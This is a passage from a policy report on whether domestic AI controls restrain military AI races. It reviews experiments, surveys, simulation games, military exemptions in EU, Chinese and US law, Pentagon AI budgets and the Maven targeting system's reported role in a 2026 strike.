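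The researchers then examined how each choice related to the previous round, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, chosen after they had seen the first results, so its findings are more likely to be due to chance. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the two most detailed versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.9 and 1.8 times as high (coefficients of 0.64 and 0.61). Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would do so about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

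One-sided restraint, in the form of a Safe move, made a Safe reply more likely, and many participants gave one. But a Safe reply was far from guaranteed, as more than half of all choices in the experiment were Unsafe.

The strength of this response is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline level of recklessness. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last move fell to 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants may have reacted to each other round by round, or pairs may have settled early into a shared pace. Participants who opened with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later. The researchers warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one move on the next, because every choice also reflects the whole history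 of the race.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, a participant who was one step behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher than one who was level. That result only just reached significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those in front were slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe again. The case after two Safe moves matters most for restraint, and there the company that is behind has a clear reason to choose Unsafe, because if both sides keep choosing Safe, the gap never closes and it loses.

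Nobody in this experiment had to choose Safe. A closer test of a domestic control would bind one player to Safe for several rounds, tell the other player about the rule, and compare the result with pairs in which both were free to choose. It could also vary whether the bound player could escape the rule in an emergency. It would also help to let a setback hurt both players, because Fernández Domingos and Han studied only a danger that each player brought on itself.

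### Surveys that mention a foreign rival

A government's room for restraint depends partly on what its public will accept. Survey experiments test this by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz 2016) defends an early experiment, which found that Americans became more favourable to autonomous weapons when the question presented the weapons as protecting US troops or as more effective than the alternatives. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz making the same point about rivals, saying that moral qualms go away once adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

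Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that the experiment included only scenarios that favoured the weapons. Respondents who read about malfunctions or dead civilians might have become more opposed. Carpenter added that half of the respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading the favourable scenarios. Without any scenario, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them, though the sample was not representative of the population. Horowitz replied that political leaders frame such questions in real debates too, so it is worth knowing how far framing moves opinion. They disagreed about whether the experiment measures the public's conscience, but both accepted that opinion shifts with context.

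In a newer Gallup poll, 39 percent of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, 53 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. Neither account describes random assignment to the two questions. If the same people answered both in sequence, some may have guessed how the second question was expected to change their answers.

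This result does not imply that support would drop by 14 points if a rival held back. Many respondents probably already assumed that foreign programmes existed, since 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades. People may also be quicker to believe that a rival has built a weapon than that it has given one up. None of the surveys described here told respondents that a rival had adopted a limit and then measured whether they wanted their own country to do the same.

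Studies with Chinese respondents suggest that a foreign threat has a less automatic effect on public opinion. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, motivated by the concern that earlier experiments mostly questioned Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. The experiment varied the type of enemy and the risk that the weapon would misidentify its target. The risk of misidentification affected support, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. However, people may think differently about an enemy in combat than about a state that is building weapons in peacetime.

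*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more favourable to military AI. A one-point difference in trust on a seven-point scale went with a difference of about 0.05 points in support. Distrust of China had no clear link with support anywhere, even in the United States and Taiwan, and distrust of the United States did not go with greater support among Chinese respondents.

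In the same survey, people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest the security dilemma as one explanation, in which people who fear rivals' AI want it for their own armed forces. They cite *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) as evidence that perceived competition raises support. But people who follow AI closely may rate both its dangers and its uses highly, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

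The questions about civil AI regulation mention rivals even less. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties still favoured all five of the survey's proposals for domestic regulation. These results weaken the claim that voters would abandon safety rules as soon as someone mentioned the drawbacks. But a general argument about innovation may alarm voters less than news of a specific Chinese breakthrough would.

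Many people seem to want AI rules that bind other countries as well as their own. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China, to judge varying packages of rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the United States, 74 percent favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons under the supervision of a UN agency, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Among students at elite Chinese universities, however, 43 percent opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems and 35 percent supported it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*.

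A rival might find it hard to recognise some of the restraint that the public favours, because research on weapons that a country doesn't plan to deploy could still look like preparation for war. In a poll reported by ITIF (2026), a US technology policy think tank, only 21 percent of Americans wanted their country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and 49 percent wanted it to research them but not deploy them. But 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to defend itself against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy its own.

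### Games with governments and companies

Simulation games add elements missing from the surveys and the computer race, such as negotiation, secrecy and the relationship between a government and its own companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the others play AI companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. They race towards AI that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team takes up to two political actions and decides what research to pursue, and it can keep some of its moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

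A typical session had 8 to 12 players. Most groups came from universities, training courses, student societies and think tanks, and four came from AI companies. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 10 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for such work. Of the sessions held in person, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China.

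The government teams tried to regulate AI at home, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count these attempts and describe the frequency of most patterns only in words. Governments usually acted after a product had caused trouble, and their measures dealt with that product rather than the next one. In most games, companies moved faster than the rules. Some teams were still discussing misinformation and data protection while companies were close to automating much of the economy. Governments that acted firmly at the start sometimes turned to other goals later. Teams rarely prioritized audits, although companies often secretly broke their promises.

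Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns in simulation games, none of which involves a government slowing down because its rival had regulated itself. Cooperation usually came about when governments intervened, for instance by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. In the few games where teams agreed to slow AI or develop it jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheated.

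In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, which often helped lead to a safer outcome but didn't guarantee one. However, no team ever delayed its final, most powerful system because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all the games. Games tended to go better when players paused development before they reached that stage, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider such a pause perhaps less realistic.

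In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The losing side feared for its survival as an independent state, no matter how safe the leader's technology was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often required guaranteeing each side's autonomy. This resembles the advice, drawn from the race models, to reduce enmity. It also suggests that domestic safety rules can achieve only so much, because they may reassure a rival that a system will work as intended but not about what its owner intends to do with it.

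The games also included an informal version of a supplier restriction. Teams playing US technology companies often resisted government requests to build autonomous weapons. In quite a few games they eventually agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policies. Many then did the work in secret, so a rival that relaxed because it knew of the original refusal would have been mistaken.

Some of these outcomes follow from the game's design. The designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster in the game than they then expected it to in reality, so slow regulation is partly an assumption of the game. The study also leaves out sessions with a "policy tree", a later addition that drew on research into governing advanced AI and might have given the government teams better options. Three facilitators who had helped design the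 game and refereed it also interpreted the sessions, largely from memory, with written reports for only 17 of the 43.

Discover's *Any Ban on Killer Robots Faces a Tough Sell* describes an earlier exercise about a rival's first use of a weapon. In October 2016, Chatham House, a London think tank, asked 25 experts to respond to an imaginary attack by Chinese autonomous drones on a Vietnamese naval base. Some played the United States, Israel or European countries, and others played institutions such as the defence industry. The exercise showed how hard it would be to persuade major governments and their arms manufacturers to sign a ban. Like the Gallup question, it tested the reaction to a rival that had gone ahead, so it doesn't show what the experts would have done if China had held back.

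### How far the players resemble governments

The tendency to copy a rival is probably the finding that carries over best to states. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people also copy each other in repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so the result does not depend on this one group of participants. The size of the effect may not carry over. The participants were 28 on average, 44 percent were South African, and they played for a few pounds. Each decided alone, within two minutes, and saw exactly what the rival had done. A defence ministry can read a foreign law but may not know whether the foreign army obeys it, and its own reply may take years to pass through budgets and procurement. Both differences should make reciprocal restraint weaker or slower between states than between volunteers. But governments, as in the models of long races, have more time to reward restraint.

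Survey answers can affect military policy only if officials pay attention to them, which Jungherr and colleagues did not measure. Horowitz told the student newspaper that research supports the idea that public opinion has some influence on foreign policy. That influence is easier to trace in a country where voters can remove a president than in China, so similar survey answers in the two countries may not lead to similar policies.

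Role-players have goals and constraints closer to those of officials, but they have to imagine how the officials think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Many players, most of them from Europe and the United States, were also more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. In the games, China generally tried to reduce risk more consistently than the United States did. This may reflect how these players imagine the Chinese government more than how it would behave.

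The players never delayed the final system, although many already knew about the dangers of advanced AI and some worked on those dangers professionally. One would expect such players to be more cautious than real executives and officials. They may have pressed ahead partly because a session compressed about a decade into less than five hours. A team that waits in the last turn of a game has no later turn in which to benefit, whereas a government that delays a weapon by a year can still deploy it the year after.

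## What domestic AI laws and military rules cover and exempt

In the race models, a domestic control can change a rival's behaviour only if it binds a military programme or something the programme depends on. Legal texts help to establish whether it does. In the European Union, China, the United States and Russia, civil AI regulation mostly does not cover the armed forces, and the most detailed public limits on autonomous weapons are rules that the US defence ministry wrote for itself.

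### The European Union's military exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include some police work and the screening of job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data and make human oversight possible.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems in so far as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (current text, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope*). The exemption applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself. A further clause exempts systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there only for these purposes. The Act would therefore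 not apply if an American company used AI on servers in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European army.

ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) notes that the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", with no mention of national security. France, supported by Italy and Sweden, led the effort to widen the exemption, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026).

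*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for the exemption. It cites the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states, and it calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military and defence uses of AI, including lethal force. Both reasons concern who should regulate military AI, and neither implies that it is safe enough to go unregulated.

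Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, which include every EU member, China and Russia, to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but it does not prescribe how to test software. The Centre for Future Generations points out that the law of armed conflict has no provisions written for algorithmic decisions in combat.

The exemption applies to each sale or use separately, so one civilian customer does not bring every use of a product under the Act, though the word "exclusively" might suggest otherwise. Four cases involving the same image-recognition software show this.

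- A company sells the software only to an army. The Act does not apply.
- The army lends it to the police for a week. The Act applies to the police, who must make sure that the software complies.
- The company markets it to both the police and the army. The company must make the product comply, but the army's own use remains exempt.
- The company sells it only to the police, and an army later adopts it. The army's use is exempt, even if the army changes nothing in the software.

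The European Commission's short summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This is misleading because the recital also exempts the military use of systems designed for civilians, which is the case that matters most for dual-use technology.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, follow the recital's reading but are not binding. They give the example of a private operator that uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence for a national agency. That use is exempt, but ordinary police use of the same technology is not. The EU's own police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, fall under the Act. The hardest disputes will therefore probably concern where national security ends and policing begins, since terrorism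 can belong to either.

Courts may also read the exemption more narrowly than governments do. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 surveillance case, the court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity and held that EU law applied once a state imposed obligations on private companies. The AI Act's exemption also covers private companies. No case had tested it when Vogiatzoglou wrote, and the surveillance ruling might not apply to weapons.

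#### Military systems in civilian hands

A military system that moves into civilian use must then comply with the Act, but nobody will have checked it against the Act's requirements during its development. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who thinks a check at that stage comes too late because regulators could no longer fully examine how the developer had collected its data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that procurement and certification standards already govern military systems and are mandatory in practice.

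Those standards may make a system reliable without protecting the people it monitors. A surveillance system could pass every military test and still rely on data that a civilian developer could not lawfully use. The EU also has no institution that tracks AI from its defence research fund after a project ends, so its move into civilian use may go unnoticed. If it does, people at home face risks displaced from the exempt sector.

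#### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify compliance. It changed Article 2's provisions on regulated products and data protection but left the military exemption as it was. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until those dates, a military system that enters a high-risk civilian use is subject to the Act's bans but not yet to these requirements.

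Most of the EU's direct limits on military AI are conditions on its funding. The European Defence Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people. This condition does not stop member states from buying such weapons with their own money. The European Parliament has twice called for a worldwide ban on these weapons, but its calls are not binding.

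### China's rules for public services

China has no single AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write separate rules for particular technologies and risks. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and rules on synthetic voices and faces in early 2023, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

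China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services matter most for the large models that armed forces might adopt. They took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, covering training data, personal information, content and security. Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. It does not name the armed forces, but an army that runs a model for its own staff is not offering it to the public, so it falls outside the measures without a specific military exemption. A company that supplies both the public and the army would still have to follow the measures for its public version.

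Two broader Chinese laws, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, leave the protection of military networks and military data, respectively, to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

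A more general law may follow. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng named comprehensive AI legislation among the government's priorities for the year. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up legislation covering AI from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reported that the plans include safety standards, regular reviews of the rules, and a transition period for companies. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws.

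Wang described a law that is still being planned, and Báo Mới's account does not mention the armed forces. If the new law follows the two existing ones, it will leave regulation of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission. Rules on data and computing power could still apply to companies that supply the military.

### State laws and the Pentagon's directive in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI. Federal agencies apply existing laws to it, and the Trump administration has emphasised removing barriers to its development. Some states have passed their own AI laws. The main ones on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) are in California and New York.

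California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for similar reports.

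Neither law governs how the Pentagon uses a model. States have little power to direct the federal government, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities. But both laws bind companies, including some that supply the Pentagon, so a safety report written for California could describe a model that the military also uses.

#### Directive 3000.09

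The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows these weapons but requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment well before an attack. For example, a commander might send a weapon to spend 30 minutes destroying radars in a given area and leave it to find each one itself.

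An autonomous weapon subject to the directive's review procedure needs senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the Pentagon's policy and research chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal. They consider, among other things, whether the weapon can keep to the intended area and time, how the design limits the harm from a failure, and whether the testing plan is adequate. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief, review whether it has performed reliably in realistic conditions and whether its operators can understand and control it. Lawyers must also review the weapon at both stages.

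Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast for a person to respond to, or systems, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

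These limits leave out much of the competition over military AI. Software that proposes targets to an officer does not by itself need the senior review, although it may have more influence on who is killed than a new missile does. The directive also excludes cyber operations, where Scharre expects adoption to be quickest.

The department can change the directive without a vote in Congress, but it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it does. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 did not repeal the directive, but it called for the rapid removal of internal obstacles to AI and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is such a requirement, so it has less protection than a law would. OpenAI's agreement with the department a month later still cited the 2023 version, which suggests that both sides regarded it as current policy.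 Under the strategy, officials are also to seek contracts that permit any lawful use of a supplier's model, which makes the directive more important where a company has given up its own limits.

### Russia and the four systems compared

Russia has relied on a national AI strategy and a 2020 law that mainly loosens restrictions, temporarily relaxing existing rules so that companies can test new technology. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a separate ten-year military plan that focuses on fielding autonomous weapons. Russia's armed forces have published little about any limits on their use of AI.

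| Jurisdiction | Main civil duties | Position of the armed forces | The military's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans on some practices; duties for general-purpose models; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Exempt when a system's use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states set their own; the EU's defence research fund has a human-control condition |
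| China | Rules for public services on data, content, security and labelling; wider law planned | Internal use falls outside the generative AI measures; the Central Military Commission governs military networks and data | Mostly unpublished |
| United States | No general federal statute; California and New York regulate frontier developers | State laws do not regulate military use | Directive 3000.09: senior review of some autonomous weapons, no ban |
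| Russia | National strategy and rules for trials of new technology | Separate military planning | Little published |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found military exemptions across its sample but did not count defence rules. Governments often keep these rules unpublished, so researchers cannot tell whether a blank entry in a comparison table reflects a secret rule or no rule. The same problem affects comparisons of the United States with China or Russia. The Pentagon publishes more than its Chinese and Russian counterparts, but this does not prove that US forces accept tighter limits.

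### How civil law reaches the armed forces anyway

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, argues that armed forces cannot count on exemptions to shield them from civil law. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published the paper, and PrimerAI, a company that sells AI to defence customers, sponsored it. The Atlantic Council states that its donors do not determine its conclusions, but Cheverton urges defence officials and suppliers to take part in debates on civil rules, which is in PrimerAI's interest because those rules might affect it. Cheverton describes how civil law could affect defence but does not estimate how much it has done so.

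The EU's AI Act affects military AI most directly through general-purpose models. The Act's military exemption refers to AI "systems", meaning finished applications, and does not mention the models inside them. The research exemptions in the same article name both systems and models, so the difference may be deliberate. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the duties on models continue to apply alongside those on systems. A company that sells a model to the public in Europe must therefore meet those duties even if an army is among its customers. For the most powerful models, the duties include safety evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. If a company delays a model or changes its behaviour to comply, the army may also receive it late or changed. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model sold only to armed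 forces.

Data laws can also affect military AI. Privacy and copyright laws affect what companies may use to train their models, including models they later sell to an army. Restrictions on sending data across borders could hinder allies developing a system together. In Europe, the court rulings that Vogiatzoglou describes extend data protection law to some national security work, such as when an agency uses personal data that internet providers first collected. The AI Act's exemption does not override those rulings.

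Liability for damage matters mostly outside combat. The law of armed conflict governs an autonomous vehicle in battle, but a civil court might have to decide who is responsible if the same vehicle hits a car on a public road during training. A costly judgment could lead suppliers to demand higher prices or legal protection from the government. Cheverton also expects that future US state laws might affect the National Guard, whose units answer to state governors for much of their work.

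Finally, a civil law can affect even armed forces that it exempts completely, because it can shrink the market for products they buy. In a hypothetical case, a company spends $90 million to develop a surveillance tool and expects to sell 800 licences to police forces and 100 to armed forces. It must recover $100,000 of the development cost from each licence. If a law closes the police market, it must recover $900,000 from each military licence. The armed forces then have to pay more, find a substitute or do without.

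A supplier to both markets could also build two versions, only one of which complies with civil law. Vogiatzoglou expects some developers to need separate versions but doubts that a system built only to avoid the Act would be profitable. If one version is cheaper than two, armed forces may buy the civilian one, with its safeguards and limitations. This is more likely for office software than for a weapon, which has no civilian version.

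Civil regulation could also speed up military adoption of AI in some areas, even if it slows it in others. Armed forces might save time by using risk assessments and testing tools that companies developed for civilian customers. Common standards would help military and civil aircraft share airspace and could make it easier for allies to connect their systems. Cheverton recommends that defence ministries support this kind of work.

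All these routes depend on how much technology and expertise armed forces share with civilians. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes growing military reliance on public models, commercial cloud computing and civilian researchers. It warns that shared computing centres might become lawful targets in war if they contribute effectively to military action. Because of this reliance, rules on civilian data centres and research can also affect armed forces, though they would have less effect on an army with its own computers and models.

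### What an exemption proves

Civil AI law may still affect military work indirectly, despite the military exemptions. An exemption is good evidence of what legislators wanted, which in the EU's case was to leave military decisions to governments and international law. Its consequences, however, depend on what companies, courts and customers decide. The possibility of indirect effects does not show that any have been significant.

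Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Mint, found that China's testing requirements initially delayed some model launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI. Chinese models still came within months of the American frontier. The effect on the Chinese armed forces is harder to judge. A delayed public launch need not delay them, because they could use the model before its release. They could have fewer suppliers if companies left the field, though others may have filled the gap.

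It is too early to see the full effect of Europe's civil AI rules on military programmes, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The lack of visible delays so far is therefore weak evidence of what the duties will do later. Companies may already be changing their products in anticipation, though Europe's rearmament could hide the effect. Researchers could detect it through process tracing if they found records showing that an armed force had changed a supplier, price or delivery date because of a civil rule.

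Directive 3000.09 can reassure other states more than the AI Act can, since it applies to the armed forces and deals directly with weapons. But other states can see that it allows waivers, and they cannot check how the Pentagon conducts the reviews it requires. Unpublished Chinese or Russian rules offer even less reassurance, however strict they may be.

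## Military AI programmes in the United States, China, Russia and Europe since the controls were adopted

Legal texts show what a control covers, but budgets, contracts and deployments are better evidence of whether armed forces did less once it took effect. The main controls are the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023; China's measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023; and the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024.

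Military AI activity has not visibly slowed since the controls were adopted. The United States has asked for far more money and used AI to help choose targets in a major war. China's army has sought AI for command, intelligence and cyber operations, Russia has developed drones that can pick their own targets, and several European states are rearming. But only the American figures cover enough years to show growth, and the definition of what they count changes over that period.

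### American spending since the 2023 directive

The Pentagon requested $874 million for AI in fiscal year 2022, $1.1 billion in 2023 and $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon’s priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024). The 2024 request, the first after the department revised its directive, was about 60 percent higher than the 2023 request.

The request for 2025 was again $1.8 billion because a deal in Congress to suspend the limit on federal debt also capped spending, as DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024) explains. Someone comparing the years before and after the directive might mistake the flat request for a delayed effect of the new rules.

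The totals also depend on what counts as AI. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* describes a keyword search that found $20.9 billion of AI-related programmes in the 2025 request, almost 12 times the official figure. A search like this can include the full cost of a programme in which AI plays a small part. By Deltek's count, the 2025 request was $2.4 billion lower than the amount Congress had approved for 2023, whereas the official count rose in the two years after the directive.

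In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The money was spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The new category includes remotely operated vehicles, some of which may use little AI, so the increase from $1.8 billion is partly due to a change in what the Pentagon counted.

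| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI | $0.9 billion |
| 2023 | AI | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | AI | $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | AI | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 | Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion |
| 2026 | Defences against drones | $3.1 billion |
| 2027 | Drones, defences against drones and other autonomous systems | $74.2 billion |

The 2026 and 2027 figures are easier to compare. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for what the department calls "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Together, these amounts are about four and a half times the two 2026 figures combined.

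Much of this money would buy things other than AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts. The largest, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned vehicles. Another $14.4 billion would protect more than 250 sites against drones, $13.5 billion is for logistics under attack, and $4.3 billion is for the people and exercises needed to operate the machines. The part closest to AI is $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

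The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) accounts for most of the increase. It received $225.9 million in 2026, and the department sought up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

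DAWG replaced Replicator, a programme that the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 Replicator was struggling, which a commentary in Defense One (2026) blamed on criticism in Congress, unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home within the department. The programme's troubles are therefore not evidence that the directive, revised two years earlier, held it back.

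#### What Congress is likely to pay for

The request is far more than Congress seems ready to approve. All of the $53.6 billion depends on the same stalled $350 billion package as the $46 billion for AI computing. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a package of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

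The annual spending bills drafted by committees in both chambers of Congress contain smaller sums. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for DAWG, while the House committee's bill gives it $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Neither bill was law in November, when the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported.

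The House figure is less than 2 percent of the request, but it would more than quadruple DAWG's budget. The budget therefore looks likely to grow even if the package fails, though much more slowly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that without the package the department could not "buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

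This dispute is about budget procedure and has little to do with AI safety. The package depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for recurring purchases this way, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The two clear constraints on American spending since 2023, the debt deal and this dispute, both came from ordinary budget politics.

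### Maven and the school strike in Minab

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, helps military staff to analyse intelligence and find targets. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent checking each target.

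One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

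Of the reported causes, an outdated record could mislead a planner who used no AI, and an ignored warning would be a failure of command. Over-reliance on AI would mean staff trusted output they should have questioned. The causes could also have combined, because a faster process leaves people less time to notice that a record is old. Until investigators publish what each person and each piece of software did, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much AI contributed.

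Domestic controls did not keep AI out of targeting. Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of software just because it proposes targets. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, although Anthropic had placed limits on its military use. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

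### What China's army has asked companies to build

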